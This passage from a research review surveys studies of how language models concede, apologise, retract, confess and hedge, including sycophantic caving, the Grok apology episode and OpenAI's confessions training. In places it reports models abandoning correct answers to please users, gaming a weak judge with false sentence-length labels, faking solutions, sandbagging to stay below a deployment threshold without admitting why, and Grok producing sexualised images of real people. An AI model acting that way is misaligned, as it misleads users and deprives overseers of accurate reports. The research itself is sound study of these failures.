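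| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Right at first | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
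| OLMo 2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

(MMLU is a broad set of exam questions and ARC a set of school science questions. The changes for OLMo, and for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with short replies, are small enough to be chance.)

With a limit of 96 tokens, a Qwen model's reply is usually cut off mid-reasoning, and challenging its answer appears to leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it. With 1,024 tokens, the same challenge improves accuracy. The longer limit had much less effect on how many right answers the models abandoned. Tests that force a short reply therefore make models look more sycophantic than they are, mostly because they hide the models' corrections of wrong answers.

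Whether an empty challenge helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If it was right with frequency $a$, drops a share $k$ of its right answers and corrects a share $c$ of its wrong ones, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

which is positive only when $a < c/(c+k)$. For OLMo on the science questions, this threshold is 74.2%. It was right 76.6% of the time, so the challenge did slightly more harm than good. The rule is harsh on accurate models. One that is right 96% of the time, as models were on Alnasser and colleagues' factual questions, would have to correct its wrong answers 24 times as readily as it drops right ones just to break even.

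Lee also counted replies that opened with a concession, such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but kept a correct answer. The two larger Qwen models never gave such replies. On the exam questions, OLMo conceded but kept 80% of its right answers and abandoned another 19.7%, so it almost never kept a right answer without conceding. OLMo's opening concessions are therefore almost no help in predicting whether it will keep a right answer.

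When Lee made OLMo answer without writing a reply first, the model never changed its answer, so the switch must happen while it is writing. An opening concession may lead the rest of the reply towards a new answer, much as changing one word of style can affect what follows. Reasoning about the question could also cause the switch, and Lee didn't test the two separately.

### Is the right answer still there?

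If a model repeats a user's false claim, its activations may still distinguish the claim from a true one. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this with prompts in which the user states an answer, such as "I believe 18 − 12 = 5", and then asks the model. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. They computed one difference-in-means direction for agreement with false claims and another for agreement with true ones.

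In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for false and true agreement were almost identical and mainly separated agreement from disagreement. By the middle layers, they distinguished false from true agreement almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.97. Steering the model with the direction for false agreement made it accept more false claims but hardly changed how often it agreed with true ones. The directions diverged in much the same way in other models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

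A high cosine similarity between two directions can be misleading. In a different comparison, Lee found a similarity of 0.785, where 1 means identical, but directions computed from randomly shuffled labels scored between 0.6 and 0.9, so Lee withdrew the result. The same problem might have inflated the near-perfect similarity that Vennemeyer and colleagues found in the early layers. It would not explain why the similarity fell to about 0.07 in later layers.

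A model can therefore agree with a false claim while its activations distinguish that claim from a true one. This doesn't establish that the model still represents the right answer, because the activations might show only that something is wrong with "5", without encoding "6". The model also accepted almost no false claims unless steered, so most of the examples of false agreement used to find the direction must have come from prepared text rather than from the model giving in to a user.

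Tran's conversations are closer to the Canberra case, because the model did give in to the user's objection and P(True) was low for its new answers. But a low P(True) for Sydney doesn't imply a high P(True) for Canberra.

Lee's experiments show that caving is partly connected to doubt. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with long replies, the probability it had given to its first answer predicted whether it would cave, with an AUROC of 0.80. Adding a probe on its activations raised the AUROC to 0.84. But the model also abandoned 11% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

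Steering made the model keep wrong answers as well as right ones. Lee steered this Qwen model towards keeping its answer in a version of the test where it had to reply at once. Caving fell from 6.1% to zero, but corrections also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same. Steering only where a classifier predicted that the first answer was right raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, the gain would have been 6.9 points. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.81, so the model's activations contain useful information about its mistakes, but not enough to decide reliably when it should give way.

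### Conduct after an apology

People also judge an apology by what the speaker does next. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the standard version, each player gets 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets none and the other player gets 10.

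The researchers told two copies of the same model how the last round had supposedly ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and picked a reason such as remorse or repairing trust. After seeing the other's decision, each chose whether to cooperate in the next round. In a second experiment, an apologising player could also take over some of the other's penalty points as compensation.

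GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had not. Mistral Large 3 apologised just as readily when the other player had exploited it as when it had defected. So some models can apologise mostly when they are at fault, at least when the prompt states who did what. When a user simply objects, the model has to work out whether it made a mistake.

| Model | Cooperated after apologising for defecting alone | Cooperated after apologising for mutual defection | Paid compensation after defecting alone | Cooperated after paying |
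|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 100% | 29 of 30 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 99% | 8 of 30 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 79% | 14 of 30 | 36% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 49% | 30 of 30 | 60% |

After defecting, Claude cooperated more often if it apologised (73% of the time) than if it didn't (41%). After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated less often if it apologised (49%) than if it didn't (94%). GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised so regularly after defecting that there are almost no cases without an apology for comparison. Paying compensation didn't make an apology reliable. Claude paid it in 14 cases and then defected in nine of them.

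Some of this may be confusion rather than bad faith. In several messages, Claude proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing the option that was actually defection, and then chose it. The models also decided when to apologise, so apologies may accompany cooperation without causing it. The game tests behaviour one round later within a single prompt, but without some form of memory, a model cannot act on a promise to a user about future conversations.

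### What users make of apologies

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz also worked on an experiment on how people receive these messages. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people three conversations with a chatbot. In one it got a reservation time wrong, in another it invented a citation, and in the third it suggested nursing and teaching to a girl who turned out to prefer engineering. Participants chose between pairs of apologies. A rote apology said only "I'm sorry", an explanatory one also explained how the mistake happened, and an empathic one focused on the harm to the user. The same correction followed every apology for a given mistake.

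Over 1,326 choices, people liked explanatory apologies best and rote ones least. After the biased career advice, though, they preferred the empathic apology, and some thought the explanation, which mentioned stereotypes in the training data, was an excuse. For the invented citation, participants had no clear favorite. Few believed that the chatbot could feel anything. Those who credited chatbots with less agency were more likely to choose the empathic apology, so people can like an expression of sympathy without believing that the chatbot feels it.

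If raters share the participants' preference for explanations, preference training will reward an apology for including a reason, whether or not the reason is true. The researchers wrote the explanations in the study themselves, but a chatbot generates its own and may get them wrong. In an example from Magnus and colleagues, a chatbot running on a Llama model replied to a user that linking to its sources might breach copyright. When the user persisted, it withdrew this explanation, cited its training data and instructions instead, and apologised again.

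### Grok's two statements

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them in revealing clothes. On 1 January 2026, a post on Grok's account began, "I deeply regret an incident on Dec 28, 2025". It described an image of two young girls, called the incident a failure in safeguards, apologised for any harm and said xAI was reviewing the matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children* (2026) quoted the post as the chatbot's apology.

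The post's wording has several of Smith's features. It states facts, accepts responsibility, names the standards Grok had violated and expresses regret. But Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) pointed out that Grok had written it at a user's request and that xAI itself had made no statement.

At another user's request, Grok also wrote a defiant version, which began, "Some folks got upset over an AI image I generated—big deal." Orland (2026) quotes it in *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images*. The two posts appeared within 24 hours of each other. A person who published both would seem dishonest or worse, but Orland argues that neither should count as an official statement, because a language model largely produces what its questioner wants to hear. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026)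 criticised Reuters, CNBC and other outlets for reporting that Grok had apologised.

But Grok refused when dril, a well-known joke account, told it to take back the apology and call its critics paedophiles. It replied, "No can do—my apology stands," Ars Technica reported. This may not mean that the contrition was more stable than the defiant post suggests, because dril's request combined a retraction with a vile accusation, and Grok may have refused only because of the accusation. A fairer test would be to ask Grok the same neutral question about the incident in many fresh conversations and count how often it expressed regret.

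The post was also written in the name of xAI, which could change the system. According to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), the first official response came two days later from X's safety team, which blamed the users who had prompted Grok and did not apologize for what Grok could do. The New York Times (2026), using data from an analytics company, reported that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

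On 8 January, X restricted image generation on Grok's account to paying users, and later banned requests there for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The account then did not respond to most such requests. Nine Reuters reporters tried the separate Grok chatbot after X announced the new limits. It still produced sexualised images of people who had not consented, even when the reporters warned that the pictures would humiliate the people shown.

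## Admitting a mistake without being asked

In a retraction, a model gives an answer and then, in the same reply, says that it was wrong, as in "The capital of Australia is Sydney. Actually, that's not right." It doesn't have to give the correct answer, Canberra. The user has not hinted at a mistake, whereas an objection alone may be enough to produce an apology, and asking a model to check its answer hints that there is something to find.

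### Wrong answers the model could recognise

A model can't be expected to retract an error it can't notice, so Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, built test sets of errors that each model could recognise. They used two kinds of question that models often get wrong. One asks for someone with a given profession born in a given city, and the other for a child of a celebrity's little-known parent.

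If a model named Hillary Clinton when asked for a politician born in New York City, Yang and Jia asked it separately where she was born and what her profession was. They kept only the wrong answers that the model's replies contradicted, for instance by giving Clinton's birthplace as Chicago, and the right answers that its replies confirmed. They then put each answer back after its original question, as if the model had just written it, and let the model continue.

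The three main models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, rarely retracted their wrong answers. Llama 3.1 retracted 26% of its wrong answers about birthplaces and 15% of those about celebrities' children. Qwen2.5 retracted 11% and 3%, and OLMo 2 retracted 13% and 1.5%. The answers that the models did retract were usually wrong (77% to 99%).

These rates vary with the model and the wording of the question. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model retracted 53% of its wrong answers about birthplaces. Rewording the question as "Can you name…?" raised the smaller Llama model's rate from 26% to 46%, while asking it to "just name one" lowered the rate to 6%. Wrong answers go unretracted partly because the model often ends its reply before it could retract anything. On the birthplace questions, Llama stopped straight after the name 74% of the time. When Yang and Jia forced it to continue by adding "is" after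 the name, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers. Adding "is" made no difference on the questions about celebrities' children.

### Momentary belief

A model that doesn't retract a wrong answer might represent it as wrong without saying so, or it might represent the answer as right while writing it. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 right and wrong answers to unrelated trivia and science questions. None of this data involved retraction. They then applied the probes to the model's activations at the end of each answer in their test sets, and called the probes' output the model's internal belief at that moment.

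The probes were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. The test sets contained only errors that the model could recognise in a separate conversation, so its momentary belief often disagreed with its stored knowledge. Ordinary uncertainty didn't explain the retractions. Three measures of it, including how much the model's answers varied across repeated samples, predicted retraction with AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.53.

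The separate questions show that the model has Clinton's birthplace stored, but not that it has ever connected this to the original question and concluded that the answer is wrong. The models produced too few right answers, so Yang and Jia took some from an answer key, and a probe may react differently to answers the model would not have chosen. If the probe measures how committed a model is to an answer, as Tran's experiments suggested, it would predict retraction better than it predicts truth.

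Steering gives stronger evidence that the reading matters. Yang and Jia took the difference in means between right and wrong answers in the unrelated data, and added or subtracted it at the last token of each answer. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the birthplace questions, along with two later experiments. (The last column is calculated from the reported precision and recall, for a test set in which half the answers are right.)

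| Condition | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26% | 3% |
| Steered towards "wrong" | 93% | 87% |
| Steered towards "right" | 1% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned to retract | 85% | 24% |
| Fine-tuned, steered towards "wrong" | 100% | nearly 100% |
| Fine-tuned, steered towards "right" | 28% | 3% |
| Steered according to a correctness probe | 74% | 18% |

Steering all three models towards "wrong" made them retract more than 70% of their answers, and steering them towards "right" brought the retraction rate close to zero. Steering towards "wrong" overrode whatever distinction the model had been making between right and wrong answers, so Llama retracted right answers almost as often as wrong ones.

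The push works in at least two ways. It makes the model less likely to stop after the name and more likely to add a detail such as a birthplace, which may expose the error. It also changes the information that later tokens receive from the answer. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token counts, and value vectors carry the information taken from it. Yang and Jia copied one or the other from a steered run into an unsteered run, with "is" added after the name. Copying the attention weights raised Llama's retraction rate for wrong birthplace answers only from 57% to 59%, while copying the value vectors raised it to 98%.

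The same direction had some effect on mathematics. In 188 solutions where Llama had made a mistake, steering towards "wrong" around the first incorrect token led it to the correct final answer 38% of the time. Steering towards "right" also fixed 18% of them, so part of the gain probably came from disturbing the calculation in any way.

Retraction therefore fits the connection view of trained phrases, since the model's words follow an internal signal and change when researchers change that signal. But the signal can be wrong even when the model has the relevant facts stored. According to Yang and Jia, the mismatch usually arises before the model comments on its answer, between what it has stored and how it represents the answer it has just written. Someone who compared only the model's words with its answers in a fresh conversation might conclude instead that it was hiding an error.

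### Teaching a model to retract

Yang and Jia also fine-tuned the models on similar questions, adding "is the correct answer" after right answers and "is not the correct answer" after wrong ones. The training examples had passed the same checks as the test sets, so their labels matched what each model had stored.

After fine-tuning, Llama retracted 85% of its wrong birthplace answers, but also 24% of its right ones, up from 3%. The steering direction from the original model still worked, and the original probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. Yang and Jia concluded that fine-tuning had made the model's momentary beliefs more accurate, rather than just teaching it a format. However, the probes read activations just before the fine-tuned model writes its verdict, so they may partly detect the words it is about to write.

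For the experiment in the last row of the table, Yang and Jia trained a separate probe on the model's own right and wrong answers, then steered the model towards "wrong" only when this probe classified an answer as incorrect. The probe was 82% accurate on similar questions. So the original model's activations carried information about whether its answers were correct, but this information didn't ordinarily determine whether it retracted them. Calling the other probe's reading "belief" depends on its effect on the model's behaviour, and a different probe would have made the model appear to know more.

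### Does training data explain the silence?

Example replies seldom contain mistakes, let alone mistakes followed by corrections. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted correction words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in fine-tuning datasets. In five ordinary chat datasets, the median example had none. In two sets of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170.

To test whether models fail to correct errors they could recognise, Tsui put the same error in one of two places. Either the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, or the assistant had apparently just written it. The self-correction blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is in the assistant's reply:

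$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the assistant's reply})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}$$

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, on tasks ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics.

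That figure is weak evidence of how often models overlook their own errors in normal use, because Tsui planted the errors. When Tsui presented the models' real errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The comparison also changes more than who made the error. A user who writes "The answer is 3" seems to be asking whether that is right, and the model starts a new reply instead of continuing an old one. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who is speaking from the effect of where the error appears in the conversation.

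Still, many models can correct a planted error if something prompts them to. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces, almost none of them about mathematics, cut it by 76%. On the hardest of the three test sets, the original model recovered from at most 11% of errors in its own replies, while the fine-tuned one recovered from 23%.

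Tsui also found a direction that separates errors in the user's message from errors in the assistant's reply. Steering along it made Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters correct more of their apparent mistakes. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work by another route. (*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) offers a mathematical account of the blind spot based on how errors propagate through a model's attention layers.)

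Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had more control over the training data because they trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems. They kept the arithmetic easy, so the challenge was to calculate the quantities in an order that worked. A typical mistake was to start on a quantity before finding the numbers it depended on.

In one group of models trained only on correct solutions, a probe could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be calculated. But when a model had started calculating one too early, the probe detected this only about 60% of the time. The gap makes sense because a model is most likely to make a mistake where its internal signal is also wrong. The probe's overall accuracy can therefore make a model seem much more aware of its errors than it is.

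Ye and colleagues sent the model back a step whenever the probe detected an error. On one set of hard problems, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. A new model trained from the start on solutions full of mistakes, each followed by a marker meaning "go back", reached about 95%. Training on mistakes rarely caused the new models to make more of them, except when about half the training steps contained one.

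Adding the corrections later was much less successful. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional parameters, did not teach correction to models trained only on perfect solutions. Full fine-tuning did, but it needed about as much data as the original training. Tsui's fine-tuning also used LoRA, but it worked with a few thousand examples. This is probably because Llama had already been trained on ordinary text in which people correct themselves, so fine-tuning only had to make an existing ability easier to trigger. Missing examples can explain much of why models don't admit mistakes unprompted, but adding them will not help with errors the model cannot detect.

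### "Wait" in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they retract far more often than ordinary assistants. Tsui found that the blind spot in reasoning models was small and sometimes negative. It returned when a Qwen3 model ran with the same parameters but its reasoning mode switched off. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered from 4.5% of planted errors without reasoning, 79% with "Wait" added, and 89% with reasoning.

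In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of open models and found that it usually comes from the training data. Developers have sometimes taken its spread during reinforcement learning as a sign that models are discovering how to reflect. In 18 runs of reinforcement learning on base models that hardly used the word, accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 43 percentage points, but only one model began to write "wait" regularly. In another experiment, the researchers taught a small model to use the word and then rewarded it for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 78%, and it stopped writing "wait".

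Kou and colleagues tested whether "wait" follows real errors in the output of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. They gave the model the beginnings of solutions with and without a planted arithmetic mistake, then checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

| OLMo 3 7B | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

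So "wait" is connected to errors, and in this model reinforcement learning strengthened the connection. It also made false alarms more common. If one passage in ten contained an error, an invented rate, only about 24% of the passages followed by "wait" would contain one:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.737}{0.1 \times 0.737 + 0.9 \times 0.254} \approx 0.24$$

This model was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. In a related model that had supervised fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning changed the response to errors much less.

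Models sometimes write "wait" when they are only checking an answer, not retracting it. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes cases where the word comes before a jump in the probability of the answer from cases where it comes after, when the model has already reached its solution. Kou and colleagues cite other work in which such turning points coincided with shifts in what probes read as belief, which would make the turning points more like the retractions that Yang and Jia studied.

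Even a well-placed "wait" may not improve the answer. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million reasoning traces and found that real changes of strategy were rare and seldom improved accuracy. *FoE* (2026) reports that reflection removed very little of the accumulated error in such traces. These findings are consistent with Tsui's results, because a model can recover more easily from a single planted mistake than from a chain of its own.

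### Confessions

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, to admit mistakes in a separate report. After the main answer, a system message asks the model to list the instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. This isn't retraction in the strict sense, since the model has to be asked, but the request is the same whether or not the model has done anything wrong.

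A separate reward model scores only the honesty of the report. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting to a shortcut. Ordinary preference training gives the whole reply a single score, and an admission of failure may make the reply less attractive to a rater.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why rewarding honest admissions might work even if the judge isn't given the truth in advance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so faking earns more reward on average. When the model then reports what it did, a lie might also fool the judge half the time, but honesty earns more if an honest admission convinces the judge more than half the time. An admission is often easy to verify because the model can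 point to what it did.

The argument is weaker for a report that wrongly claims everything is fine. Checking that claim can be as hard as checking the original answer, so a judge that missed the problem once may miss it again. Confessions should therefore work best for shortcuts that are obvious once someone points them out.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as breaking instructions or exploiting a flawed test. On average, the chance that it failed to comply and then didn't confess was 4.4%. This seems to be a share of all cases, not of violations. If so, a model that broke instructions in 20% of cases would have left 22% of its violations unreported.

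In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the answer and the confession. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training continued, the judge caught fewer of these failures in the answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of them.

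Most missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not registered its mistake. A reward for honesty can't make a model report an error that it represents as a correct answer, which is the same limit Yang and Jia found with retraction. The reward might still help if writing the report leads the model to check its work again.

In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. Training made the model more likely to say plainly when it had behaved badly and to count this as a failure, but changed little when it had behaved well. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. It often admitted to giving wrong answers, but not to doing so to stay below the limit.

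They also gave confessions to a monitor, a model used to detect misbehaviour. On tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, the monitor often did worse with confessions than with the written reasoning of the model it was checking, though confessions sometimes helped. A confession has a fixed structure, so it may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about, whereas written reasoning sometimes reveals them by accident.

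## Hedges and the uncertainty behind them

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "I think", "probably" or "if I remember correctly", that lowers the confidence a listener would place in a claim. It doesn't withdraw the answer, as a retraction does, or withhold it, as a refusal does. An assistant that says "I think it's Canberra" has still answered the question. A numerical confidence report, such as "I'm 70% sure", also conveys doubt, but researchers usually have to ask for one. A disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor" or "consult a doctor", is about who is speaking or what the user should do next, and it can be appropriate even when the rest of the reply is true.

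Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define how much doubt a form of words conveys. If someone makes a claim $P$ with the utterance $U$ in context $C$, its verbal uncertainty is

$$\text{VU}(U \mid C) = 1 - \Pr(P \mid U, C)$$

where $\Pr(P \mid U, C)$ is the probability a listener would give the claim after hearing the utterance. In their example, someone asks for the 29th largest city in England. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener would give Bournemouth a 90% chance after the reply "Bournemouth" and a 40% chance after "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". The verbal uncertainty is then 0.1 for the first reply and 0.6 for the second.

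This definition doesn't refer to the speaker's own doubt, and listeners interpret hedges differently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also hedge for reasons unrelated to doubt, such as politeness to a superior. Ji and colleagues used a language model in place of a human listener. It scored several sampled answers to each question, and they averaged the scores.

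### A direction for expressed doubt

Ji and colleagues looked for a direction in activation space that controls verbal uncertainty in Llama, Mistral and Qwen assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They prompted each model to express its uncertainty while answering trivia questions, then selected the questions with the most and least doubtful answers. To get the direction, they subtracted the mean activation for the confident group from the mean for the doubtful group, both taken at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer.

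From the middle layers onward, directions from three different question sets were very similar. Adding the direction to the activations made all three models' answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction taken from one set of questions also worked on the other two.

They then checked whether expressed doubt follows semantic uncertainty. They measured this uncertainty by semantic entropy, which is the spread of meanings across repeated answers. The table shows the correlation between the two before any steering; 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

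| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The figure of 0.05 probably overstates the mismatch. The smaller Llama model refused 43% of the PopQA questions. When a model answers "I don't know" every time it is asked the same question, its answers all mean the same thing, so semantic entropy is zero even though the wording expresses a lot of doubt. Ji and colleagues treat such cases as an artefact of the measure. The model refused only 9% of the NQ-Open questions, so the correlation of 0.38 there is better evidence of a real mismatch.

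To reduce the mismatch, they steered the model whenever a detector flagged a probable error. The strength of the push was the gap between semantic and verbal uncertainty, with both on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\alpha = \text{clip}(\text{SU} - \text{VU},\; 0,\; \alpha_{\max})$$

The clipping means that the method adds doubt where the wording is too confident but never removes it. The next table gives averages over the three question sets, before and after steering. (The share of hedged errors is the difference between the paper's figures for all errors and for confident ones.)

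| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors afterwards | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 3.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 6.3% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 8.5% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 3.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

Steering reduced confident errors by about 30% in relative terms, averaged over the four models. But in the smaller Llama model and in Mistral, it turned more of those errors into refusals than into hedged answers. Hedged answers that weren't refusals were rare before steering, so the direction may partly represent declining to answer.

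Some of the improvement also came from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. On TriviaQA, a random push of similar size cut the smaller Llama model's confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, and a push in the real direction cut them only slightly more, to 19.0%. The direction clearly mattered on NQ-Open, where a random push cut confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2% and a push in the real direction cut them to 26.2%.

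The doubt these models express is therefore partly separate from their semantic uncertainty. Researchers can raise or lower the expressed doubt directly, and without intervention it is only loosely related to how much a model's answers vary.

### Do hedges match confidence?

In March 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked them to identify the source. According to Ulmer and colleagues, ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

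Yona and colleagues had introduced a more systematic test in 2024. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. For each claim $a$ in a reply, the model's confidence $C(a)$ is the share of its other sampled answers that don't contradict the claim, and the decisiveness $D(a)$ is how certain the wording sounds, from 0 to 1. A reply with claims $a_1, \dots, a_n$ then has the faithfulness

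$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(1 - \big|C(a_i) - D(a_i)\big|\Big)$$

The final score is an average over ten groups of replies, sorted by confidence and weighted equally. A model that always sounds certain has $D = 1$, so $F = C$, which averages about 0.5 across groups spread evenly from 0 to 1. Without the grouping, such a model could score well just because the questions were easy.

Yona and colleagues found that even strong commercial models often sounded sure of answers that varied from sample to sample. Eikema and colleagues found much the same in three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, which scored 0.52 or 0.53 on PopQA. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised the scores only to 0.55–0.59.

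Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, were less pessimistic. They pointed out that Yona and colleagues had checked their scoring of hedges against human ratings of only 18 phrases, so they collected ratings for 10,000 sentences and trained a small model on them to score hedges. The raters often disagreed. After the team removed ratings far from the average, only 1,622 sentences had the three usable ratings required for the test set.

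They also changed the question to whether hedges separate right answers from wrong ones. The table gives AUROCs (0.5 is chance) on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions.

| Model | Hedges, plain question | Hedges, when asked to hedge | Stated number | Semantic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | not tested |
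| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

When asked a plain question, most of these models gave hedges that were almost no help in telling which answers were wrong. GPT-5 mini was an exception, with a score of 0.76, but the scoring counts a refusal as zero confidence, so that score may reflect its refusals more than its hedges. It scored only 0.54 on NQ-Open.

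Tao and colleagues conclude that models have information about their uncertainty but need an explicit instruction to express it in hedges. Claude Sonnet 4's results fit this conclusion well, since a sentence of instruction raised its score from 0.62 to 0.82. GPT-5's results don't, because its hedges stayed close to chance even when the prompt asked for them, although its stated numbers were fairly informative. Models may therefore differ in whether they express uncertainty better in words or in numbers. Newer models have since replaced these and may hedge differently.

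The same model may also hedge more or less depending on its audience. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 250 trivia questions and assigned them roles. In a neutral setting, most of the models expressed confidence only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. When they played a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. The role also changed how well the hedges matched wrong answers, even though the questions were the same. This supports the overlay view, which holds that a hedge is a way of speaking that fits the situation. People also hedge more when they speak to superiors, so the models may have learned the habit from ordinary text.

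The choice of words may also cause a mismatch. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, a hundred estimates of the probability of an event such as a flood or an allergic reaction. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for each, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They mostly chose the same phrase for the same input, but sometimes picked a stronger phrase for a lower probability.

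Putting the most likely probability in the prompt did not solve the problem, so a model can choose badly calibrated words even when it doesn't have to rely on an internal signal. However, most of the nine models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the score also penalized models for leaving some of the phrases unused.

### Training hedges to match

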